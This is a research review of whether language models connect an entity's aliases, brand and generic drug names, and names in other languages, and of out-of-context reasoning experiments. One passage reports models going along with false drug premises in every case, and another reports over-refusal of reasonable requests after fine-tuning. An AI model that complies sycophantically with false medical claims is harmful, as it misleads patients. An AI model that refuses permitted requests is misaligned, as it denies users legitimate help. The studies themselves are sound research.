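Nishida and colleagues also tested whether Pythia-12B could confirm that two names belong to one entity. They asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" For each true pair they made two false ones, one by replacing a random character in a name and the other by substituting a similar entity found with FastText vectors.

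The model answered yes for 33% of the true pairs and 29% of the false ones, so it could barely distinguish them. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true pairs and on false pairs, was 52%, when guessing would give 50%. In the early version of the dataset, though, it kept most of its correct answers when the name changed.

The test is somewhat unfair. It counts "Stan Covaleski" as a true match for "Stan Coveleski" because Wikipedia lists that misspelling, but it would count another one-letter misspelling as false. Most readers would accept both as attempts at the same name. Pythia is also a base model, trained only to continue text, so it may handle yes-or-no questions badly regardless of what it has learned about the names. Qwen2.5-7B did much better in Gopal and colleagues' test, though it also missed many real aliases.

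Pythia-12B's balanced accuracy at confirming that two names match was highest for other names and abbreviations, the class with the least consistent factual answers. It was close to chance for spelling variants, which had the most consistent answers. Initialisms and long names had similar balanced accuracy, though long names gave more consistent factual answers. So the ability to confirm that two names match doesn't explain when a fact is available under both. The model could reach the same fact from similarly spelled names without having learned any statement that they are the same.

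### Brand and generic drug names

Models can match a drug's names well but still answer differently depending on which name the prompt uses. Most drugs have a generic name, such as acetaminophen, and one or more brand names, such as Tylenol. Researchers can test whether facts transfer between these names as they would for a person or place, although a drug is a kind of thing rather than a particular one.

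Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, replaced generic drug names with brand names in 726 medical exam questions. Doctors checked the new questions and removed any that the replacement had made inaccurate or ambiguous. Accuracy fell by 4% on average. Llama-3-70B, one of the better models at the time, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. Yet the larger models matched brand and generic names correctly more than 97% of the time in a multiple-choice test.

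One possible reason for the drop is that models memorized the exam questions, and replacing a name makes a question less like the memorized version. The researchers found that 99% of the test questions from one exam and 34% from the other overlapped with text in Dolma, a public collection of training text. But accuracy fell less on the exam with more overlap. A model that has memorized a question may still recognize it with one word changed, in which case memorization would hide part of the effect of replacing names.

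Generic names also contain information that brand names usually lack. Many end in a standard suffix that indicates the type of drug, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, added real suffixes to made-up stems and found that models treated the resulting drugs as real. For example, they treated "dimicillin" as an antibiotic for bacterial infections. The researchers then replaced the stem, the suffix or both in the names of 653 real drugs, to see which part a model's answers depended on. For 120 of these drugs, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct relied mainly on the suffix when choosing a definition. For 384, its responses to the real name and to a nonsense word did not reliably differ.

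This could explain part of the drop in exam accuracy without any failure to connect the names. If a model infers from "-cillin" that a drug is an antibiotic, replacing the generic name with a brand name removes that clue. The model may never have learned much about the drug under either name. Mo and colleagues didn't test brand names, but researchers could test this explanation by comparing drugs whose generic names have an informative suffix with drugs whose generic names don't.

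Even when a model has learned that two names match, it may not apply that knowledge. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, gave five models requests that treated two names for one drug as different drugs, similar to "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol". GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, although earlier tests had shown that they could match the names almost perfectly. Llama3-70B refused most often, but still refused fewer than half.

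These models may have complied because of a tendency to go along with users, not because they failed to connect the names. When Chen and colleagues told the models that they could refuse and prompted them to recall how the drugs were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and explained that both names meant the same drug. The models had the information but hadn't used it when given the original request.

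Fine-tuning had a similar effect. After training on 300 such requests with suitable refusals, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 requests about a separate set of cancer drugs, up from 12, and gave the correct reason in 79 cases. It also refused more often when the two names were a writer's real name and pseudonym, though the training included no such pairs. Some of the increase was probably a general tendency to refuse more, because the model also refused 5 of 20 reasonable requests. But the 79 correct explanations show that it could often retrieve the match between the names without a hint in the prompt.

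## Do names in different languages lead to the same entity?

Names in different languages often lead a model to the same entity, but not reliably. Models can translate many names, yet they may answer a question about an entity correctly in one language and wrongly in another. They can use facts learned from English texts when answering in other languages, but they do so much less often than they would if all of an entity's names led to the same stored facts.

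Translated names are a stronger test than most aliases within English because the strings may share no characters. The Japanese name for the United Kingdom, イギリス, neither looks nor sounds like the English one, so a model can't match them by spelling as it could "Howard G. Buffett" and "Howard Graham Buffett". The texts that use these names are also largely separate, since most Japanese texts about Britain never give its English name. But training data includes dictionaries, translated pages and articles that give a name in two scripts, and many foreign names are transliterations, which a model could match by sound.

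### Translating names and recalling facts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested whether models that can translate an entity's name also recall the same facts about it in both languages. They used 2,619 facts in 17 languages and 12 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. In 106 of the 136 language pairs, the two languages use different scripts.

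Liu and colleagues measured what they call entity alignment by giving a model three examples of translated names and asking it to translate the subject of a fact, such as "France" in "the capital of France is Paris". They did the same for the object, "Paris", tested translation in both directions, and averaged the results. This measures the model's written answers rather than the distance between its vectors, so it is closer to a test of whether the model can identify two names as the same entity than of whether it represents them similarly.

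They measured consistency with the Jaccard index:

C = (facts right in both languages) / (facts right in at least one)

Suppose a model is tested on ten facts and gets eight right in English and five in Japanese, with four right in both. It gets 8 + 5 − 4 = 9 facts right in at least one language, so C = 4/9, or about 0.44. The tenth fact, which it gets wrong in both, doesn't count toward C.

In every model, consistency was higher for language pairs with better alignment. The correlation was above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for objects. Liu and colleagues suggest that subjects matter more because the question contains the subject's name, and the model has to start from it. However, a model trained on more Turkish text will probably be better at both translating Turkish names and answering Turkish questions, so the correlation doesn't show that one ability depends on the other.

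They also looked at individual facts, counting a fact as aligned for two languages if the model correctly translated its subject or its object in at least one direction.

| | Aligned | Right in both languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 94% | 35% |
| Gemma 12B | over 99% | 64% |
| Llama 8B | 99% | 60% |
| OLMo 1B | 59% | 12% |
| OLMo 13B | 88% | 24% |

In every model, fewer than 10% of the non-aligned facts were right in both languages. Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment is nearly always necessary for consistency, and suggest that the model memorized the exceptions separately in each language.

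The "any one of four" rule is very lenient. A fact about which country an obscure musician comes from counts as aligned if the model can translate "France", even if it can't recognize the musician's name. The figure of over 99% is therefore weak evidence that subjects' names lead to the right entities. The rule also leaves only about 1,000 of Gemma 12B's 356,184 cases non-aligned. When a model fails all four translations, the names are probably very rare, and we would expect it to know little about those entities in any language.

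The 64% for Gemma 12B also understates its consistency, because the other 36% includes facts it got wrong in both languages. Its average accuracy in a single language was 73%, so it was right in only one language for about 2 × (73 − 64) = 18% of facts and wrong in both for another 18%. When it was right in one language, it was right in the other about 88% of the time (64/73). For OLMo 13B, which learned mostly from English text, the same calculation gives 56%.

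### Adding the English name to the question

If a model fails because it doesn't recognize the name in the question, the English name should help. Liu and colleagues tried replacing the subject's name with the English one, and also tried adding the English name in brackets, as in "フランス (France)" in an otherwise Japanese question. Adding it worked better:

| | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, English name added | Consistency, original | Consistency, English name added |
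|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The gain for OLMo 13B suggests that it had learned many facts that it couldn't recall from the original name. It could understand the rest of the question and write the answer in the right language, so it was failing to connect the name to the entity. Gemma 12B gained much less, probably because it already recognized most of the names. But even with the English name, OLMo 13B got 44% of answers wrong, so it must also lack many of the facts or fail at other steps.

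A similar test by Gopal and colleagues suggests that the improvement comes more from the familiar form of the name than from Latin letters, which models usually split into fewer tokens. When asked in English whether two names belong to one person, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 28.2% of the true pairs with the names in Devanagari, half as many as with their usual Latin spelling. Automatically converting the Devanagari names to Latin letters made them much shorter in tokens but brought no reliable improvement, and the converted names rarely matched the usual spelling.

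### Concepts shared across languages

Patching experiments give more direct evidence that models use representations common to several languages. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, had Llama 2 7B translate single words. While it translated "lemon" from French into Chinese, they replaced the vector at the end of the prompt with one from a run that translated "book" from German into Italian. The result depended on the layer:

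- Up to layer 11, the model still wrote the Chinese word for lemon.
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, it wrote "limone", the Italian word for lemon.
- In later layers, it wrote "libro", the Italian word for book.

The model apparently determined the output language before the concept, so the patch could change one without changing the other.

This result could still mean that the model has a separate representation of "book" for each language. To find out, Dumas and colleagues averaged vectors for one concept across several languages. Suppose each vector is the sum of a concept part, z_C, and a language part, z_ℓ. The average over k languages is then

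z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓ

Averaging vectors from several language pairs preserves the concept part and blurs the language parts together. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would be a mixture the model couldn't use. But when the average was inserted at the word to be translated, the model produced the new concept in Chinese with an even higher probability than when the inserted vector came from a single language pair. The same improvement appeared in several other models, including Llama 2 70B.

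This is stronger evidence than clustering for premise 3, that the model uses the shared representation. But it concerns simple nouns such as "book" and "lemon", not particular people or places, and language-neutral concepts are especially useful for translation.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, applied the method to 398 nouns at 26 points during the training of EuroLLM-1.7B. The shared representations appeared early in training. Inserting them helped most with English output, less with Chinese and least with Russian, which had the smallest share of the training data.

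Körner and colleagues read the outputs and found that some of the apparent improvement had causes other than better translation. For example, the French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and averaging over languages that use different words for these removes the ambiguity. Averaging also stopped the model from copying the French word "tour" when the right answer was "tower". The improvement that Dumas and colleagues saw may have similar causes, although averaging could not have worked at all if the languages had nothing in common.

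#### Similar arrangements without any connection

Models trained on different languages can arrange their vectors similarly even if each model has learned from only one language. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) gave such models translations of the same sentences and measured how similar the arrangements were, on a scale where 1 means identical except for rotation and overall size. The average over 36 language pairs was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences.

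Zhou and colleagues then used translated sentences to calculate a rotation from the English model's vectors to the German model's. When they patched a rotated English vector into the German model during a question about a capital city, the English model's answer usually became more probable. The German model was trained on text that was at most 0.1% English, so the two models' vectors must be alike because the languages describe similar things in similar ways. The researchers supplied the connection between the two models by calculating the rotation.

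A single multilingual model could contain two such arrangements without connecting them. Suppose it represents an entity as (v, 0) when the text is in English and as (0, v) when it is in German, where v is a list of numbers and 0 a list of zeros. The distances between entities are then the same in both languages, but the dot product of any English vector with any German one is zero, so in the one-layer calculation behind premise 4, nothing learned under the English name would carry over to the German one. The averaging experiments are evidence against this complete separation for common nouns, since the vectors worked across languages without rotation.

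### Where recall fails in other languages

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, looked for the step at which Llama-3.2-3B fails to recall a fact. They tested 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. After each layer, they converted the vector at the end of the question into token scores. For Japanese questions that the model answered correctly, the English answer scored highest around layer 21 of 28, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers. The model seems to retrieve the fact in a form close to English and then convert it into the language of the question.

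Only 21.3% of the answers were correct. In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer appeared in the middle layers but the model failed to translate it. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never ranked first. These errors could come from names the model didn't recognize, questions it misinterpreted or facts it had never learned.

Lu and colleagues then added one of two fixed vectors while the model answered:

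- The first was the difference between the model's average vectors for translation prompts and for factual questions. Adding it at layer 21 raised the share of right English answers that the model converted correctly from 40% to 68%.
- The second was an average taken from prompts with five solved examples. Adding it at layer 3 made the right English answer appear more often.

Together the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average across the five other languages. Both are averages over many facts, so they contain no information about which entity a particular name refers to. For the questions the model now got right, the foreign name must already have led to enough information about the entity, and the original failure came later. OLMo 13B's gain from English names suggests a failure at the name itself. Both kinds of failure evidently occur, and how common each is probably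 depends on how much text in other languages a model has learned from.

### One store of facts or one for each language?

A model could represent an entity similarly in every language and still learn most facts about it separately in each. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, an earlier 2025 paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues, offers some evidence for separate learning. It followed OLMo 7B through training and, for each fact in each of 12 languages, counted the training documents that contained both the subject's and the object's names in that language. Late in training, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact.

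The model did recall some facts in languages in which they were rare. Most of these facts were common in English, and they mainly concerned relations involving named entities. The count also predicted recall less well in Catalan, French, Spanish and Turkish, which all use Latin letters. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the model transfers many facts from English to these languages. But many names are spelled the same in these languages as in English, so the model may not have needed to connect two different names. The high correlation doesn't rule out sharing between languages either, because facts that are common in Japanese texts are often common in English ones too.

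#### Removing the facts from one language

Changing the training data gives a clearer answer. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a small model trained on English, with 572 million parameters, and trained it further on Persian text. They made several versions of the Persian text with information about the subjects of 500 facts removed, then had each model choose between the right answer and four plausible wrong ones. The table gives accuracy in Persian on the facts that each model got right in English:

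| Persian training text | Right in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Every sentence naming the subject removed | 39.9% |
| Those sentences replaced with neutral ones that name the subject | 35.6% |
| Only sentences naming both subject and object removed | 48.9% |
| Full text | 59.7% |

Removing a similar amount of unrelated text did no harm, so the losses come from the missing information. The 39.9% is well above the 27.5% for the model with no Persian training, which indicates that some facts transfer from English. Entities with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English data showed almost no transfer, while accuracy was 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million mentions.

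However, removing every sentence about Einstein also removes everything that could teach the model that the Persian string is his name. The model then has to recognize him from the letters alone, so his Persian name is much like a newly coined alias, apart from the similar sound. Neutral sentences restore the string but don't identify him, so it isn't surprising that they didn't help.

The version that removes only sentences with both subject and object is closer to the case of two texts that use different names, because the model can still learn who the Persian name refers to. Oji and colleagues attribute its higher score to facts that leak through neighboring sentences, as when one sentence names Einstein and the next says that he died in Princeton. Leaks probably explain part of it, since accuracy also rose from 24.4% to 30.1% on facts that the models got wrong in English. But it rose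 more, by 9 points, on facts they got right in English. Some of the improvement could therefore come from transfer that became possible once the model could identify the name, though with 500 facts the larger rise could also be chance.

#### When the same name isn't enough

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied why some models can recall facts in a language other than the one they learned them in, while others can't. They trained models of about 2 million parameters from scratch on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. The facts were in two artificial languages that had different words but the same names, cities and years. Each model saw up to 30% of the facts in both languages and the rest in only one. All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they learned them in, but their accuracy in the other language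 ranged from 40% to 100%.

To measure how far a model unifies the two languages, Blum and colleagues used the average over facts of

sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

The score compares the model's vectors just before the answer when a fact is given in one language with those when it is given in another. It is the average cosine between the two languages' vectors divided by the average cosine within one language. For example, if sentences in one language have an average cosine of 0.9 with each other and 0.45 with their counterparts in the other language, the score is 0.5. Across training runs, this score correlated above 0.95 with accuracy in the other language.

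Premise 4 predicts this correlation, but the correlation alone can't show that similar vectors cause transfer, because other changes, such as teaching more facts in both languages, raise both the score and the accuracy. Blum and colleagues also found that models represent languages separately when the language of a text is easy to recognize and helps predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention more Spanish cities. Transfer improved when they balanced how often each answer appeared in the two languages, and worsened when they wrote one language in capitals and the other in lowercase. This could explain why facts transfer less easily between languages with different scripts.

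The people in these experiments had the same names in both languages, so the models never had to connect two names for one person. They still failed to recall many facts in one language that they had learned in the other. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities. A large model could therefore map "United Kingdom" and イギリス to nearly the same vector and still fail to give a fact in Japanese that it had learned in English, because its later layers also respond to the language of the question.

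## Can a model join separate training documents through an alias?

A model can do this to some extent. After training on a text that links a random string to Cleopatra, a language model can answer questions about the string with facts it learned about Cleopatra from other texts. In one experiment, models identified cities that their new training texts mentioned only by code names. These results are the most direct evidence on premise 4, that what a model learns under one name becomes attached to a representation shared with the entity's other names. Information clearly passes between documents, but most of the results fit a one-way link from the alias to the entity at least as well as they fit a shared representation.

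These experiments study *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model uses facts that it learned in training and that are not in the prompt.

### Cleopatra under another name

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on two short texts. One is "xyz Cleopatra", and the other is the question "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". They then ask the model when xyz was born. Neither text contains the answer, "1st century BC", so the model has to guess or connect xyz with facts about Cleopatra from its earlier training.

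Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*, ran this experiment with 4,000 famous people. They wrote six questions about each person's gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They rounded most dates to a decade or century because an exact date, such as Alexander the Great's birth on 20 July 356 BC, can identify the person.

The researchers replaced nearly all the names in the questions with random five-character strings. They use the term *definition* for a text that links a string to a name. Every definition and question was a separate training example, and the researchers didn't pack several examples into one sequence, so attention could never connect a definition with a question.

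Each definition also contained one of two tags, which were random strings too. In the first stage of training, one tag appeared only in correct definitions and the other only in false ones. In the second stage, all the definitions were correct, whichever tag they had.

| Stage | People | Definition | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | Correct, reliable tag | Yes |
| First | 1,000 | False, unreliable tag | Yes |
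| First | 400 | None | Yes |
| First | 400 | None, real name kept | Yes |
| Second | 400 | Correct, reliable tag | No |
| Second | 400 | Correct, unreliable tag | No |
| Neither | 400 | None | No |

The main model was Pythia 2.8B. For people in the first stage, the researchers trained it on five of the six questions and tested it on the sixth. They repeated the whole experiment 20 times with new strings and groups.

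The model answered the sixth question correctly more often for strings with a correct definition than for strings with none. False definitions slightly lowered its accuracy, which means the model took in some of them too, although they made its training questions harder to predict.

This test leaves little room for a large effect, because five facts about a person are often enough to infer the sixth. For example, someone born in the 18th century died in the 18th or 19th. Accuracy for strings without definitions was not far below accuracy for real names. The model answered a substantial share of questions correctly even for strings it had never seen, since questions such as the one about gender have few possible answers.

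Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore also asked the model directly, "What is the name of xyz?" Again, it was more likely to give the name from a correct definition than from a false one. When the definition was false, the model never named the person whose five facts it had learned under the string, so those facts were not enough to lead it to the name. But the test was hard, because many people share the same rounded facts and the false definition pointed to someone else.

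#### New definitions from a trusted source

The second stage is a cleaner test of transfer because each new string appeared only in its definition, never in a training question. When tested on all six questions, the model did better if the definition had the reliable tag.

The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, and both groups had correct definitions, so guessing should have helped equally with both. The extra correct answers must therefore come from the model connecting the strings with what it had learned about these people under their real names.

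Why the tag mattered is less obvious, because the training data contained no questions about the new strings, so treating the two kinds of definition differently had no benefit in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare the tags to signs that a text comes from Wikipedia or the anonymous forum 4chan. A model may make more use of the statement that Jack Back is David Guetta if it comes from a source that has usually been right about other names.

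The model could rely too much on the tag. In another version of the experiment, the reliable tag came with correct definitions only 95% of the time, and the other tag came with false ones 95% of the time. The model absorbed false definitions with the mostly reliable tag more than correct definitions with the other tag. When the tags didn't indicate whether a definition was correct, the model distinguished definitions only by whether they fitted the training questions.

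This is transfer between names, but it depends on a document that contains both. The experiment also tests only one direction, from facts about Cleopatra to questions about xyz. To test the other direction, researchers would have to teach the model something new about xyz and then ask about Cleopatra.

### A link that depends on word order

Definitions normally put the string before the name, as in "xyz Cleopatra". Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six orders of tag, string and name. When the string came after the name, definitions no longer helped the model identify xyz.

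This is because training on "xyz Cleopatra" teaches the model to produce "Cleopatra" after "xyz", which it must do when a question contains "xyz". Training on "Cleopatra xyz" teaches it to produce "xyz" after "Cleopatra" instead. This is an example of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer questions that start from B.

If either definition led the model to represent xyz and Cleopatra as one entity, word order should matter much less than it does here. The result fits better with a one-way association, in which reading "xyz" leads the model to "Cleopatra" but reading "Cleopatra" need not lead it to "xyz". Training on definitions in both orders might still produce something closer to a merged representation.

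The results for the order "string, name, tag" were more puzzling. The tag comes too late to influence how the model predicts the name. The model showed no clear difference between the two kinds of new definition on the name questions, but it still did better on the ordinary questions when the definition had the reliable tag.

#### Other models and simpler tasks

Larger Pythia models showed both effects more strongly, as we would expect if the task depends on knowing facts about the people. Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models also favored new definitions with the reliable tag. The results were similar for questions about 6,900 books, films and other creative works, though the tag made less difference. Results for T5-3B, which has a different architecture, were less clear, and the model almost never named the right person.

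The effects don't require knowledge of famous people. In one test, each of 8,000 strings stood for a number from 0 to 99, and the model had to answer whether that number was in a list. A small model trained from scratch used the definitions and learned to favor the reliable tag. But when the researchers gave it more training questions about each string, it could reach 99% accuracy on new questions, and the definitions stopped making a difference. A model may therefore gain little from a text that links two names if it has already learned the relevant facts under both.

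An image model trained on grids of handwritten digits also showed both effects. This kind of training seems to lead models in general to connect separate examples through a label, and they can do so without anything like an understanding of names.

### How training on one text affects another

During training, the *gradient* for a text is the direction in parameter space in which the model's error on that text rises fastest. A training step moves the parameters the opposite way. If g_D is the gradient for the definition and g_Q the gradient for a question, a small step on the definition changes the error on the question by about

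−η (g_D · g_Q)

where η is the step size. The error on the question falls if the two gradients point in similar directions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage aligns the gradients of definitions that have the reliable tag with those of the matching questions. Learning a new definition would then also improve the answers to questions about it.

They measured this alignment for the new definitions before training on them. It was higher for definitions with the reliable tag when measured by inner product and by cosine. It was no higher, and possibly lower, when measured by squared distance, which they attribute to the gradients for those definitions being longer.

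In theory, training on small batches of examples encourages aligned gradients. With Pythia-1B, the advantage of the reliable tag shrank as the batches grew and almost disappeared when each step used all the data. This supports the gradient-alignment explanation, although the trend may have started to reverse at one batch size. The researchers say they have no conclusive explanation. They also discuss the possibility that the model stores the two kinds of definition slightly differently and learns to retrieve the useful ones.

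Neither explanation requires similar vectors for "xyz" and "Cleopatra". In the single layer used earlier to motivate premise 4, the gradient for a text is δxᵀ, where x is the input vector and δ the direction of the error. The inner product of two such gradients is

(δ_D · δ_Q)(x_D · x_Q)

The second factor can be large just because the definition and the question both contain "xyz". So gradient alignment can explain how training on one text about xyz affects the model's predictions on another, even if the vector for "xyz" never moves towards the one for "Cleopatra".

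### A chatbot called Pangolin

In two other early experiments, models had a harder task. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, described seven fictitious chatbots to models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families, which are very old by current standards. According to one description, a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. The researchers then addressed the model as if it were Pangolin, asked it an ordinary question in English, and counted the answer as right if it was in German.

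Repeating each description 300 times had almost no effect, with the largest GPT-3 model scoring at most 6% across the seven tasks, compared with 2% before training. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the model scored 17%. Apparently it could act on a fact only after training on different wordings of that fact.

A harder version is closer to the Guetta example. Some texts described Pangolin's task, while others stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin. The test prompt referred only to "Latent's AI assistant" and shared no keywords with the description of the task, so the model had to connect the two through the text about the company. The best average score was 9%, from LLaMA-13B. With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. Berglund and colleagues say this can't be explained unless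 the models had combined the texts. Scores on most of the other tasks were close to zero.

The 9% probably underestimates how often the models made the connection. In the easier version, even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions but were much worse at acting on them. So a model might connect Latent's assistant with Pangolin, recall that Pangolin speaks German, and still answer in English.

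Berglund and colleagues also found that GPT-3 favored the more reliable of two sources. Two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots, and other training texts showed which outlet was usually right. When one outlet was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 gave that outlet's description for 92% of the chatbots in the test set. This test required the model only to recall a description.

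### An unnamed city

In both experiments so far, a text stated how the two names were related. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five cities code names, each "City" plus a random five-digit number, and no training example stated which city a code name stood for. Instead, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on each code-named city's distance and compass direction from known cities.

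The known cities were at least 2,000 km from the unknown ones, so the model couldn't just copy the location of a neighboring city. Each of ten models trained on 25,225 examples, or 5,045 for each unknown city. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average.

This is the most impressive of these results on relating texts. The model had to combine many examples about the code name with geography it had learned earlier under ordinary names. It is as if a model read many reports about Velmora Tash, the newly coined alias for Guetta, and worked out who Tash was although no report mentioned Guetta.

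But distances are unusually good clues. Three distances normally determine a location on the globe, and each code name had thousands. Texts about a musician rarely contain anything so precise. Treutlein and colleagues also describe this ability as unreliable, particularly when smaller models have to learn complex structures.

The 56% doesn't show how the model represents the code name. The model might give "City 12345" and "Paris" similar vectors, or it might learn a rough location for the code name and look up which city is there when asked.

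### Does the alias come to resemble the entity?

To test premise 4 fully, researchers would have to track the vector for "xyz" during training and check whether it moves towards the vector for "Cleopatra", and whether the model's answers improve as it does. The 2023 experiment with Cleopatra measured the answers and the gradients but did not track the vector.

A later experiment with similar data shows that such a measurement would need an extra control for training order. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases, split the aliases into six groups, and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another. Linear probes could then tell aliases in the first group from aliases in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases held out from probe training. Accuracy was still about 63% after 30 more passes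 through all the data mixed together.

Part of an alias's vector reflects how recently the model trained on it. Two unrelated aliases may have similar vectors because the model learned them at the same time, and an alias's vector may differ from that of the same person's canonical name because the model learned the two names at different times. A fair comparison would use a control alias that belongs to a different person but was introduced at the same stage of training.

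#### Adding one vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined the internals of Gemma 3 12B after fine-tuning it on the city task with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. In some other studies of out-of-context reasoning, researchers add these matrices to every layer. Here, doing so gave the model almost no ability to identify the city, while adding them to a single middle layer gave it some.

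The researchers then compared the vectors that the single addition produced at 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. At nearly all of these tokens, the trained matrices added a vector along the same line. Fine-tuning had apparently produced one direction that improved the model's performance on the task. Researchers call a fixed vector added to a model's internal vectors a *steering vector*.

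If the added vector pushes the model towards Tokyo on every text, the model can name the right city without having learned anything specific about the code name. A LessWrong comment on *Connecting the Dots* had raised this possibility. It is less plausible for Treutlein and colleagues' models, which had to distinguish five code names. The size of the added vector could also depend on the text, so the Trafalgar result doesn't prove that the push is equally strong on every text.

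Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training a steering vector directly and adding it only at the tokens of the code name. The model then identified the cities at least as well as after fine-tuning with LoRA. This is good evidence that changing the vector at a name can be enough to make a model treat that name as referring to a familiar entity. The rest of the network stayed the same, so the facts about the city must have come from what the model already knew.

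The researchers propose that the model already has a representation of the city, which later layers use for many tasks, and that training steers the code name towards it. If they are right, out-of-context reasoning does rely on a shared representation.

However, the steering vector wasn't the one that the merging picture suggests. The obvious choice is

v = (average vector for "London") − (vector for "City 12345")

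because adding v to the code name's vector gives exactly the average vector for "London". This worked well in early layers. But the vector that training found had a very low cosine with v, and repeated training runs found vectors that differed considerably from each other. A model can therefore treat two names as the same city even though their full vectors remain quite different.

The learned vector and v could share a small component even if their cosine is low. Suppose this component's length is a fifth of each vector's length, and the vectors are otherwise perpendicular. Their cosine is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, yet the model could be identifying the city from the shared component alone. Researchers could test this by removing that component from the learned vector and checking whether the model still identifies the city.

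Another useful experiment would be to train only the vector for a new alias. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used this method to teach models relations such as equality between new tokens. Researchers could train a token for "Velmora Tash" on some of the facts about Guetta, then test the model on others. If the model answered correctly, the new vector alone must have provided access to the facts it had already learned about Guetta.

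### Getting there in two steps

Under the linking account, a question about xyz leads the model first to Cleopatra and then to a fact about her, which researchers call two-hop reasoning. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found signs of this sequence in a model trained on two-hop questions. By layer 5, the model's vectors pointed strongly to the entity linking the two steps, and the model then began the second step. If aliases work the same way, the vectors for xyz and Cleopatra might be similar only in the layers between the two steps.

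A model that learns an alias and a fact from separate documents can't automatically combine them. "Velmora Tash is David Guetta" trains the model to produce Guetta's name, while "David Guetta was born in Paris" trains it to produce "Paris" after reading that name. The vector a model uses to produce a name can be very different from the one it computes when reading that name.

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model on artificial facts of the form "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", then tested whether it could get from A to C. It never could, and the cosine similarity between its representations of A and B was 0.02. When they added training examples of the form "B leads to B", success rose to 99.7% and the similarity to 0.96. They call these examples *identity bridges* and prove that their simplified one-layer model needs them to get from A to C.

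Ordinary training data probably provides such bridges for familiar names. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tested models by asking them to repeat a name and concluded that they learn this mapping during their original training. This would help explain why a single definition was enough to make facts about Cleopatra available under xyz.

Models may connect the names of invented entities less well than those of real ones. In a discussion of *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning*, the researchers say they have no good explanation for why models represent the linking entity inconsistently in synthetic facts but not in real ones. One idea they mention is that the model has to see an entity in many facts, sometimes as the subject and sometimes as the answer. If so, experiments that invent both the alias and the entity may underestimate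 how well models connect names for real people.

### Transfer between things that only share a property

Xu and colleagues also provide the closest available test of whether transfer goes along with similar vectors. They fine-tuned models on sentences such as these:

- "Chair is used for resting."
- "Sofa is used for resting."
- "Sofa is classified as Furniture."

They then tested whether the model would classify a chair as furniture. They varied the order of training and measured the cosine between the two things. GPT-2 learned an artificial version of the task, while the other two models used natural sentences. Each cell gives the cosine and the share of successful transfers:

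| Order of training | GPT-2 | Llama 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 0.995, 100% | 0.82, 73% | 0.85, 85% |
| Shared property first, category later | 0.80, 100% | 0.80, 86% | 0.80, 72% |
| Second half of the shared property last | 0.43, 1% | 0.64, 53% | 0.75, 33% |

In the last row, the model learned that a sofa is furniture before it had learned what the sofa and the chair had in common. In all three models, this order gave the lowest similarity and the least transfer. Xu and colleagues prove the same for their one-layer model. A fact learned about one thing carries over to another if training has already given the two similar vectors, but not if the model learns the fact while the vectors are still different.

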